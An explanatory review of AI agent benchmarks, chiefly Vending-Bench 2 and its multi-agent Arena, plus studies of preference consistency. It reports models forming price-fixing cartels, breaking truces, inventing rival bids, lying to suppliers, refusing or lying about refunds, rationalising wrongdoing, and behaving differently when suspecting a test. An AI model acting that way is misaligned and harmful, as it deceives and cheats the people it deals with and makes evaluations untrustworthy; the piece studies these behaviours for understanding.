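The older and weaker models in that study accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the strongest models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Better arithmetic or better instruction-following could explain the improvement. Showing the weaker models the expected profit on each offer would help distinguish these explanations. The negotiations also contained no planted false claims like those in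 the coffee-bean game.

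## Year-long simulations with dishonest suppliers and rivals

In these bargaining experiments, a bad deal did not affect the agent later. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' successor to its 2025 vending simulation, an agent runs one machine for a simulated year, so money it loses to a supplier in January can't be spent on stock in February.

### A year with one machine

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 fee every day. If it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the work roughly like this:

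1. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers and e-mails them to ask for prices.
2. It negotiates, orders and pays.
3. The goods arrive at a storage site, and the agent moves them to the machine.
4. Simulated customers buy more or less depending on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.
5. The agent collects the cash, deals with complaints and orders again.

A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, usually averaged over five runs.

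Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, and others offer a buyer one deal and then substitute a worse one (bait and switch). Even honest suppliers bargain for as much as they can get. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent can't take back a payment. Suppose it pays a new supplier $200 for 200 cans, and the supplier then demands another $60 before shipping them. If the supplier really will ship, paying the $60 is better than buying 200 cans elsewhere for $220, because the $200 is gone either way. The agent's mistake was paying a new supplier $200 in advance.

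Andon Labs says the benchmark measures whether models stay coherent, by which it means that an agent keeps running the business sensibly for a whole year. This is broader than what decision theorists mean by the word, because an agent that always overpaid for its stock would score badly even if none of its choices conflicted with each other.

### From $5,478 to $15,515

The record has almost tripled in less than a year. The first two figures below come from Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the others from Andon Labs' leaderboard.

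| Model | Result known by | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |

Claude Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, and its leaderboard score has a margin of plus or minus $2,094, so the two are effectively tied. GPT-6 Astra's lead is much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's result.

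Andon Labs found that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by switching to better suppliers.

Newer models don't always do better. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported an average of $9,235 over six runs for Claude Opus 5.5, less than Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol came close to Astra with $14,428, for about an eighth of the model fees. Claude Fable 5.1 reached only $5,422. Its successor, Fable 5.2, finished 12th in November, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

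### Opus 4.8 and the dishonest suppliers

Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, is the most useful case for the question of exploitation. It deceived others less than the Claude models before it, and dishonest suppliers took far more of its money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists its main problems, which fit several of the causes of a bad deal:

| What Opus 4.8 did | Causes that fit |
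|---|---|
| Sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 | A false belief, a lost record |
| Accepted supplier prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7 did | Poor bargaining |
| Often left its machine mostly empty | Poor planning, a lost record |
| Priced a Coke well above its rivals and kept the price when sales stopped | Poor judgment |
| Rewrote one strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes | A lost record |

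In one run, Opus 4.8 paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership," which is more than Opus 4.6's average bank balance at the end of a year. Even an agent that believed the supplier's promises could have checked whether the fee was worth paying. If the membership had saved 50 cents on every can, the agent would have had to buy 18,000 cans to recover the fee, or about 49 a day for a year.

That one payment may account for much of the thirtyfold difference. If the other four runs in a set of five had lost nothing, the average loss would be $1,800 per run, which is thirty times $60. Opus 4.8 might therefore have been slightly too trusting all the time, or it might have been usually careful but made a rare, very large mistake. An operator could prevent the rare large loss by capping each payment, but a cap wouldn't stop many small losses.

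Opus 4.8, not a supplier, was responsible for the overpriced Coke. Andon Labs says customers in its competitive version almost always buy the cheapest option, and Opus 4.8 could see that nobody was buying, but it wrote about "premium positioning" and kept the price. It may have believed that customers would eventually accept the price, or it may have been defending a plan it had already written down. Neither explanation requires conflicting goals, since a shopkeeper who wants only profit can persist with a bad idea of how to make it.

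### More thinking, less memory

Andon Labs was surprised enough by the result to run the model again with a different reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model writes to itself before it acts. At "High" instead of "Max," Opus 4.8 did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' hypothesis is that extra thinking damaged the agent's memory:

1. At Max, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens as it did at High.
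2. The extra text filled the context window sooner, so the system compacted the history more than twice as often.
3. The agent therefore lost details more often and remembered things for a shorter time.

A model that writes more reasoning at each step fills its context window in fewer steps. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per step and sends or receives another 3,000 tokens of e-mails and tool results. Its history grows by 4,000 tokens a step and fills a window of 69,000 tokens, the reported limit in Vending-Bench 2, in about 17 steps. With five times as much reasoning, the history grows by 8,000 tokens a step and fills the window in about nine steps.

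A lost detail could then cost the agent money. If a supplier cheats it in March and the summary leaves out the supplier's name, a search in June may turn up the same company, and the agent will have no reason to be wary.

Opus 4.8's notes, which should prevent this, had the same problem as its history. They included both biz_state and BUSINESS_STATE. If the agent writes a warning about the supplier in one and reads only the other before ordering, it will miss the warning. Two model calls could also set different prices because each had read a different version of the plan.

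Compaction can't be the only cause, though. Opus 4.8 at High wrote about as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 did at Max, so it should have lost memories at a similar rate, yet it did worse. Memory loss also isn't needed to explain a single payment of $9,000, because the price alone should have been enough of a warning.

The effort setting affects more than the number of compactions. A model that thinks for longer has more chance to reason its way into a theory such as premium positioning. It may also pay more, because the instructions reportedly charge the agent $100 per million output tokens. If that includes reasoning, an extra ten million tokens would reduce the final balance by $1,000, regardless of how good the agent's memory was.

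Claude Fable 5, released soon after Opus 4.8, didn't follow the pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it scored about the same at every effort level, well below Opus 4.7. So even if compaction hurt Opus 4.8, lowering the effort may not help other models.

Two more sets of runs would test the hypothesis better. In one, Opus 4.8 would run at Max with a context window large enough that its history was compacted only as often as at High. In the other, it would run at High, but the scaffold would compact the history twice as often as necessary. If Andon Labs is right, payments to fraudulent suppliers should fall in the first set and rise in the second.

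### What Anthropic found

In its system card for Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it worked as an agent, for example against prompt injection. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, says the model's honesty had improved quite a bit, especially in its work as an agent. Anthropic's tests and the vending machine simulation therefore both suggest that Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 but easier to attack.

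This counts somewhat against the memory explanation. Prompt injection tests don't normally last a simulated year, so a weakness that appears in them probably comes from how the model treats what it reads. But a model that is good at ignoring planted instructions could still fail to spot swindles in ordinary offers.

Anthropic adds that its safeguards close the gap between the two models in practice. That is reassuring about prompt injection, but safeguards that detect planted instructions would probably not block an overpriced membership, because the offer doesn't need to contain any.

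### Does a full window cause breakdowns?

The original Vending-Bench experiments seem to contradict Andon Labs' later hypothesis. Backlund and Petersson found that every model failed in some runs. The agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in long "meltdown" loops about something irrelevant, from which they rarely recovered. Because these failures had no clear link to a full context window, the researchers concluded that memory limits probably weren't the cause.

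The 2025 finding concerns when the context window first filled, while the 2026 finding concerns how often the agent's history was compacted. In the 2025 scaffold, the window stayed full once it had filled, and a little old text was lost at every step for the rest of the run. The date it first filled is therefore a poor guide to how much the agent forgot in the following months. The compactions in the 2026 comparison happened repeatedly, and each replaced a long stretch of history at once. More frequent compaction could cost an agent money even if nothing unusual happens on the day its window first fills.

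The failures also differ in that an agent in a meltdown loop stops running its business, while Opus 4.8 kept trading, but badly. A lost record is a much better explanation for a forgotten order or a second payment to the same swindler than for a long rant about nothing. The older result is still a good reason to doubt any explanation that blames a full context window just because it was full, including the one Anthropic and Andon Labs gave for the Wall Street Journal's shop.

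### The Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can e-mail, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

Claude Opus 4.6 was already exploiting its rivals in a year-long simulation in February 2026. Futurism reports that it formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, which it later denied, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

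In July, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in the Arena together. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to Reece's (2026) summary of a TechCrunch article, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out within days at a profit. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14.

Undercutting rivals by one cent was enough, because customers go to the cheapest machine. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day in total and split evenly among the machines when prices are the same.

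| Prices | Daily profit of the agent that cuts first | Daily profit of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| All at $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 |
| One at $2.14, two at $2.15 | $57.60 | $0 |
| All at $2.14 | $19.20 | $19.20 |
| All at $1.55 after a price war | $1.50 | $1.50 |

The agent that breaks the truce makes an extra $38.10 on the first day. If the others only match its price, it then loses 30 cents a day compared with the truce but still comes out well ahead. If they start a price war, it loses $18 a day, which wipes out the gain within three days.

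*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), an account of the same article, describes what happened next. Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight. Opus 5 sent Sol an angry e-mail but said it wouldn't report Sol to the management, because Sol's conduct was competitive, not fraudulent. Opus 5 then cut its price to $2.14, and Sol complained to the management, demanding that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified. Everyone who wrote to the management got the same reply, that it might or might not act on the report, and it never intervened.

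Sol's statements about fairness contradict each other, since it condemned a price it had introduced itself. Its actions were much more coherent. Proposing the truce, breaking it and trying to get a rival punished for following its lead all served the goal of increasing its bank balance.

### Broken truces and withheld refunds

Opus 5 soon went further than Sol. It broke 11 truces, compared with two and one for the other two models, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It also made up rival bids to get lower prices from its suppliers.

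Opus 5 still didn't win the competition. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. TechRepublic and *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) wrongly attach Opus 5's record of $11,182 to the competitive game. Opus 5 earned that average when it ran a machine without competitors.

Over six Arena games, Opus 5 refunded customers a total of $8.54, or about $1.42 a game. Anthropic's real shop had the opposite problem, as refunds tripled after the supervising agent was introduced. Refusing nearly every refund protects an agent from customers who lie about faulty products, but it also cheats customers with honest complaints. The total doesn't show how many of the complaints were fair.

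Opus 5 was less deceptive about refunds than some earlier Claude models. It ignored complaints, whereas Andon Labs had caught those models lying about having paid. On 25 July, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. That may be true across Anthropic's tests but may not predict how the model behaves in a game where breaking a promise can triple a day's profit.

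### Fable 5's cartels

In the five Arena games where Fable 5 played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two models equally likely to form cartels would differ by at least this much about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many e-mails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its e-mails were about coordination.

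Fable 5 provides one of the stronger apparent examples of incoherence in these simulations. In one run, it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation," but later considered proposing a price agreement to a rival, which it thought could pass as "market stabilization."

Fable 5's preferences may have shifted, but its circumstances had also changed. By then it and its rival were losing money in a price war over pennies. If it disliked breaking the rule as much as losing, say, $200, it would refuse a cartel that brought in $100 and join one that brought in $500 without any change in preferences. A compaction may also have removed its earlier refusal from its context. An investigator could copy the simulation at the later point, restore the refusal and see whether the agent still made the proposal. Repeating the offer at several levels of profit would show whether the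 agent had a consistent threshold for accepting.

Andon Labs puts most weight on how Fable 5 justified itself. More than any other model the company had tested, Fable 5 described an action as wrong and then found an excuse for it. Andon Labs also noticed that Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when pushed, and speculates that the model avoided whatever was easiest to detect.

The cartels didn't pay. Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

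### Honesty and resistance to exploitation

The case of Opus 4.8 may seem to show that an agent has to be somewhat dishonest to protect itself from dishonest partners. Deceiving and spotting deception do both require an idea of what the other side believes and wants. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda and asked for a price of $1.00, which the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. An agent that can do this ought to recognise the same trick when a supplier tries it.

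But an agent can recognise a trick without using it. If success required dishonesty, the honest models should be at the bottom of the table.

| Model | Solo balance | Conduct reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
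| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected every cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, never joined a cartel |

GPT-6 Astra is at the top of the table and GPT-5.5 is at the bottom, so the table gives little support for a simple link in either direction. "Honest" is also too broad a category, since Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times but kept lying to suppliers.

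GPT-5.5 is still the best test case, because it competed directly against models that cheated. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The article relies on a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, but Andon Labs' later posts also describe the model's conduct as clean.

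The water prices suggest that an honest agent can win by undercutting a cartel. When two rivals have agreed to charge $2.15, an agent that never joined can charge $2.14 and take all their customers. It earns the same $57.60 as an agent that joined and cheated, without breaking a promise. An agent without rivals has no cartel to undercut, but lying to suppliers can still lower its costs. This is consistent with GPT-5.5 making about $3,400 less than Opus 4.7 when each ran alone, though the two models differ in many other ways.

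GPT-5.5's win shows that an agent can beat cheating rivals without cheating. It is weaker evidence about resistance to fraud, because the final balance also depends on bargaining, stocking and pricing. Money sent to fraudulent suppliers is a more direct measure, and the less honest of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did send less. But this compares only two models from one company, and forgetfulness or poor judgment could account for much of the difference.

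Forgetfulness might even make a model look more honest. Models often misremember prices, so in its September post Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was still in the context window or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. If an agent paid $1.35 for a soda, lost that figure in a compaction and then told a supplier it had paid $1.00, the statement would usually count as an error. If Andon Labs judged Opus 4.8 in a similar way in May, some of the model's apparent honesty could be due to its poor memory. That wouldn't explain why, unlike earlier models, it didn't try to control its rivals' supplies.

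To separate honesty from gullibility, researchers could give Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 the suppliers' e-mails from the simulation in fresh conversations and ask which suppliers were fraudulent. If Opus 4.8 did as well as Opus 4.7, its losses in the simulation came from poor memory or from failing to act on its suspicions. If it did worse, training may have made it too ready to assume that other people are as honest as it is.

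### Orders to win, and the suspicion of a test

The simulation's instructions give the agents a strong reason to misbehave. The system prompt says that only the agent's balance after a year counts, which amounts to telling it to do whatever it takes. In the Arena games with Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, the prompt also threatened to shut down agents that made too little money, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of that model's system card. An agent that lies under these instructions may be pursuing its principal's stated goal very consistently. A real shop owner would presumably also want to avoid fines and keep customers, but fines and lost customers affect the simulated balance only if Andon Labs has programmed them in.

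Many of the agents also realised they were in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer because "customers are part of the simulation anyway." Opus 4.8 sometimes tried to guess what punishments the simulation might contain. It turned down one offer to collude because it judged collusion risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused because it thought collusion was wrong. An agent that refuses because it might be punished will probably behave worse once it decides that nobody is checking, as in an Arena where the management never acts.

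An agent that lies only to simulated people can still be coherent, since its choices depend consistently on whom it thinks it can hurt. The danger for a real shop is that the agent might mistake real customers for part of a test and refuse them refunds it would otherwise have paid.

Fable 5.2 seems to have been more cautious because it knew it was being tested. 新智元 reports that the model recalled the paper describing the benchmark, including that each product had its own price sensitivity, reference price and base level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up, that complaints were part of the test and that its trading partners were fake. It was partly right, since suppliers may cheat or fail under the published rules. But it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly.

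Caution like this costs money. Suppose an agent wants to buy 400 cans, which it can sell for $2.50 each. A new supplier charges $1.00 a can for large orders and $1.30 for orders of 50. If the supplier is dishonest, it will take the first payment and send nothing.

| Plan | Profit if the supplier is honest | Loss if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Order all 400 at once | $600 | $400 |
| Order 50 at a time | $480 | $65 |
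| Order 50, then the other 350 | $585 | $65 |

Ordering everything at once is the best plan only if the agent is at least 96% sure the supplier is honest. Ordering 50 at a time is never the best plan here, because one order is enough to show whether the supplier delivers. The third plan gives up $15 of possible profit to avoid a possible loss of $335. It works only if the agent remembers the following month which suppliers delivered, and a supplier that behaves well at first and cheats later could still defeat it.

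## Direct measurements of consistency

A bad sale can have many causes, so some researchers leave out the shop and ask a model to make thousands of choices with nobody trying to cheat it. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models this way, using 500 short descriptions of possible events. Much of the later work responds to its results.

### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

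The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The procedure went roughly like this:

1. The researchers showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model could answer only with a letter.
2. They usually asked each question ten times, then swapped the options and asked again.
3. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program chose which pairs to ask about, concentrating on close ones.
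4. They gave each outcome the average score *μ* and spread *σ* that best fitted the answers, and checked whether these predicted choices they had left out.

The predicted chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ( (*μ*(x) − *μ*(y)) / √(*σ*(x)² + *σ*(y)²) ),

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal curve. If *x* scores one point more than *y* and both spreads are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time.

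The researchers also sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of the sets. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest. The fitted scores also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

An average rate below 1% is low, but a supplier needs only one cycle to run a money pump. Five hundred outcomes make about 20.7 million sets of three, so a rate of 1% would mean about 207,000 cycles. The supplier would still have to find one and get the model to pay for each swap, which the researchers didn't test.

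### Wording and order

Mazeika and colleagues tested how sensitive GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are to wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, changed the labels, and placed the questions after long software logs. The scores correlated strongly across versions. But a correlation can stay high even when the scores of a few items change a lot, and a customer can exploit an agent if the price of just one item depends on how he asks.

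The question is ambiguous because it doesn't say that choosing one outcome prevents the other. A model asked to compare "a stranger recovers from an illness" with "you receive $500" might pick the more surprising good news without meaning that it would let the stranger die. This ambiguity matters for the most alarming results in *Utility Engineering*, such as the estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The trade would be explicit if both options said what happens to everyone.

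Order effects are more relevant to shops. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was listed as option A. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and always took the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking A is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose, and they count such answers as ties. Counting them this way made the scores fit the models' other choices much better.

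That reading is plausible, but a tie on average can still cost an agent money. Suppose the agent picks whichever option is listed first, both at $2,500 and at $3,500. A trader offers $2,500 for the agent's car and lists the cash first, so the agent sells. The trader then offers the car back for $3,500 and lists the car first, so the agent buys it and ends up with the same car and $1,000 less. An agent that was indifferent only at $3,000 would have refused both deals.

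*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models were coherent about the economic content of their options but also reacted to features that should make no difference. Further training could change the main failures.

### Tests with tasks, ladders and prices

A model faces no consequences when it chooses between imaginary events, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they picked. Cycles were again rarer in more capable models. Several models had large position biases, which the researchers removed statistically when estimating the strength of each preference.

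In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reached a less favourable result using statements from *Utility Engineering*. They wrote each statement in seven versions, from least to most desirable, and kept 100 of these "ladders." A model then compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. The rate at which the model chooses a statement should never fall as the statement becomes more desirable, but on average only 59.5% of the sequences of choice rates met this standard. The models could usually recognise the more desirable version, since they picked it about 97% of the time when they compared two versions of one statement directly.

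The test is strict because one small dip fails a whole sequence. It is also lenient, because a flat sequence passes, and a model that ignored the ladder completely would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of sequences that never went down, 80.1%, and the lowest share with a clear trend, 58%. The three sizes of GPT-5.4 show a similar tension:

| Model | Never went down, without / with reasoning | Clear trend, without / with reasoning |
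|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% / 58.2% | 86.1% / 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% / 74.3% | 82.3% / 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% / 58.6% | 77.2% / 66.3% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more coherent and that greater size doesn't reliably do so. The middle-sized model beat the largest one. But some of the gain from reasoning may come from answers changing less in response to the ladder.

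Questions about prices test consistency in a setting closer to shopkeeping. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models what a person would pay for various items, and what payment would make that person indifferent to exchanging one for another. The answers didn't fit a single utility function. Suppose a shopping agent estimates that its user would pay $20 for a plain lamp, $30 for a brass one, and $15 to exchange the plain lamp for the brass one. A seller can charge $20 for the plain lamp and then $15 for the exchange. The agent would approve both deals, and the user would pay $35 for a lamp that the agent estimated was worth $30 to him.

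### One ranking with slips, or several rankings

A model may answer inconsistently because it makes random errors in applying one ranking, or because it has several rankings and uses a different one each time. An operator can reduce random errors by asking the model repeatedly and taking the majority answer. If the model has several rankings, the majority answers can still form a cycle, as they did when three model calls voted on drinks.

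*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open models. If a model has one ranking with random slips, and it picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more than random slips could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. In one set of dilemmas about a runaway car, gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

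A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' answers better than a single ranking did. But for four of the seven models, two or more rankings seemed necessary even for questions comparing the populations of US cities. Each of those questions has one right answer, so some of the extra rankings probably reflect different guesses rather than different values.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found little support for the same idea. Of 60 sets of moral choices by five models, 36 fitted a single ranking but only 13 fitted a mixture of rankings. Fit also depended on how serious the cases were and on the order of presentation. The two studies used different statistical tests, so the question remains open.

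### Systematic and varying errors

A model that makes mistakes may make the same one every time or a different one each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured which is more common. It builds on an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. The early evidence was a survey in which separate groups of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and by coherence.

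The 2026 study splits error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from their own average. The study defines incoherence as total variance divided by total error. Suppose the right price for a case of water is $30:

| The agent quotes | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
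|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $20 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| $20 or $40, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| $29 or $31, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues adapted this formula to each task. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and on software repairs, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

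The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were still more incoherent, although they were correct about as often. By contrast, giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. A long answer may therefore be more a sign of uncertainty than a cause of inconsistency. Andon Labs blamed extra reasoning for Claude Opus 4.8's losses in the vending simulation, but Andon Labs had raised an effort setting, which is closer to the budget test than to the comparison of answer lengths.

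Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions. Its share tended to rise on the hardest questions, but that trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell much faster than variance as models got larger.

The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that variance's share of the error means little when the total error is tiny. For example, the last agent in the table counts as completely "incoherent" even though it is never off by more than a dollar. The post adds that a rock would count as perfectly coherent. Both points are fair, and operators should look at the size of the variance as well as its share.

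This measure also differs from decision theorists' idea of coherence. An agent whose preferences always form the same cycle has no variance, but a supplier can still money-pump it.

Averaging several answers can reduce this inconsistency. When the researchers did this with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. A shop's scaffold could collect 25 separate quotes and send the customer only the average, which would cut the second agent's variance from 100 to 4. Averaging wouldn't help the agent that always quotes $20.

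### The same task eight times

Customer-service tests come closer to a shop agent's work. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent for a retailer or an airline talks to a customer played by a language model. The agent can look up and change records but must follow the company's policy. Code checks whether the final database matches the only correct result and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information.

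Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent trials of a task, averaged over the tasks. If a task succeeded in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* trials out of *n*. With nine successes in ten trials, the estimate for two trials is 36/45, or 80%.

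If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding in each trial of a task, its chance of succeeding in all eight trials is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single trials on retail tasks, but it succeeded in all eight trials of a task only about 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard, that second figure would have been about 2%. It was higher because GPT-4o handled some tasks reliably and repeatedly failed others. An agent with an average success rate of 90% could therefore succeed in all eight trials anywhere from 43% of the time, if all tasks are equally hard, to 90% of the time, if it always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth.

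Scores on single trials have risen, but unevenly. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists these results from October 2026 for Kolibri-1, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha:

| Type of task | Success |
|---|---|
| Telecom support | 94.7% |
| Airline | 76.7% |
| Retail | 69.9% |
| Banking | 38.1% |

The telecom score implies a rate between about 65% and 94.7% over eight trials, again depending on how the failures are spread. On a separate leaderboard, Steel.dev's *tau bench*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 65.8% overall and GLM-5 scores 63.2%. The two leaderboards cover different versions of the test, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

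Some failures come from errors in the test. Princeton's *Benchmark* page says 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. For the other 26, Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists agents with success rates from 44.6% to 83.1%. The agent at 44.6% was among the least affected by rewording of its instructions, so an agent can be consistent in this sense and still fail more than half its tasks. *J-tau* (2026) says that the benchmark's way of combining scores makes some models look better than they are. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated customers are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

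These customers also have an ordinary problem to solve and aren't looking for a weakness in the agent. pass^k counts all failures equally, but it matters to a shop whether the agent wrongly refused a refund or wrongly paid one.

### Why variation favours the customer

The agent that quotes $20 or $40 for water worth $30 would sell at the right price on average if customers accepted every quote. But a customer who hears $40 can leave and ask again. If each quote is independent, he will get $20 after two attempts on average. The shop will then sell nearly all its water at $20, even though its quotes average $30, because customers choose which quotes to accept.

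A customer can usually try again after a refusal, but the shop may be unable to undo a concession, such as a refund it has paid or goods it has handed over. In the retail part of τ-bench, an agent can modify a pending order only once, so even an honest mistake can be final.

If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of causing a loss, the chance of at least one loss in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

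For a loss rate of 0.5%, like that of the GPT-5.1 seller in the coffee-bean game, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 500 | 92% |

To keep the chance below 5% over 200 attempts, the shop would need a loss rate of about 0.026%, or one in 3,900.

Real attempts may not be independent. If one of 200 tricks always works and the others never do, a customer who picks one at random and repeats it 200 times has a 0.5% chance of success, but a customer who tries all 200 is certain to succeed.

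An operator can limit the number of attempts, or keep a record of refusals so customers can't get a new answer by starting a new conversation. A second check that independently stops 90% of bad concessions would cut the chance of a loss over 200 attempts from 63% to about 10%. Holding large concessions for review makes them less binding, which is partly how Andon Labs avoided most of the Happy Hour losses.

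### Whether consistent choices protect an agent

No study appears to have tested the same agents for both consistency in stated choices and resistance to exploitation. Wang and colleagues name Dutch books as a risk for models without stable preferences, but didn't try to construct one.

Stated choices may not predict conduct. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted scores to seven models' choices and predicted about 94% of the choices they had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. Blind judges preferred texts written for outcomes the model ranked highly 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Texts written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models were able to write better.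 A shop agent might likewise rank profit first when asked and still give away its stock.

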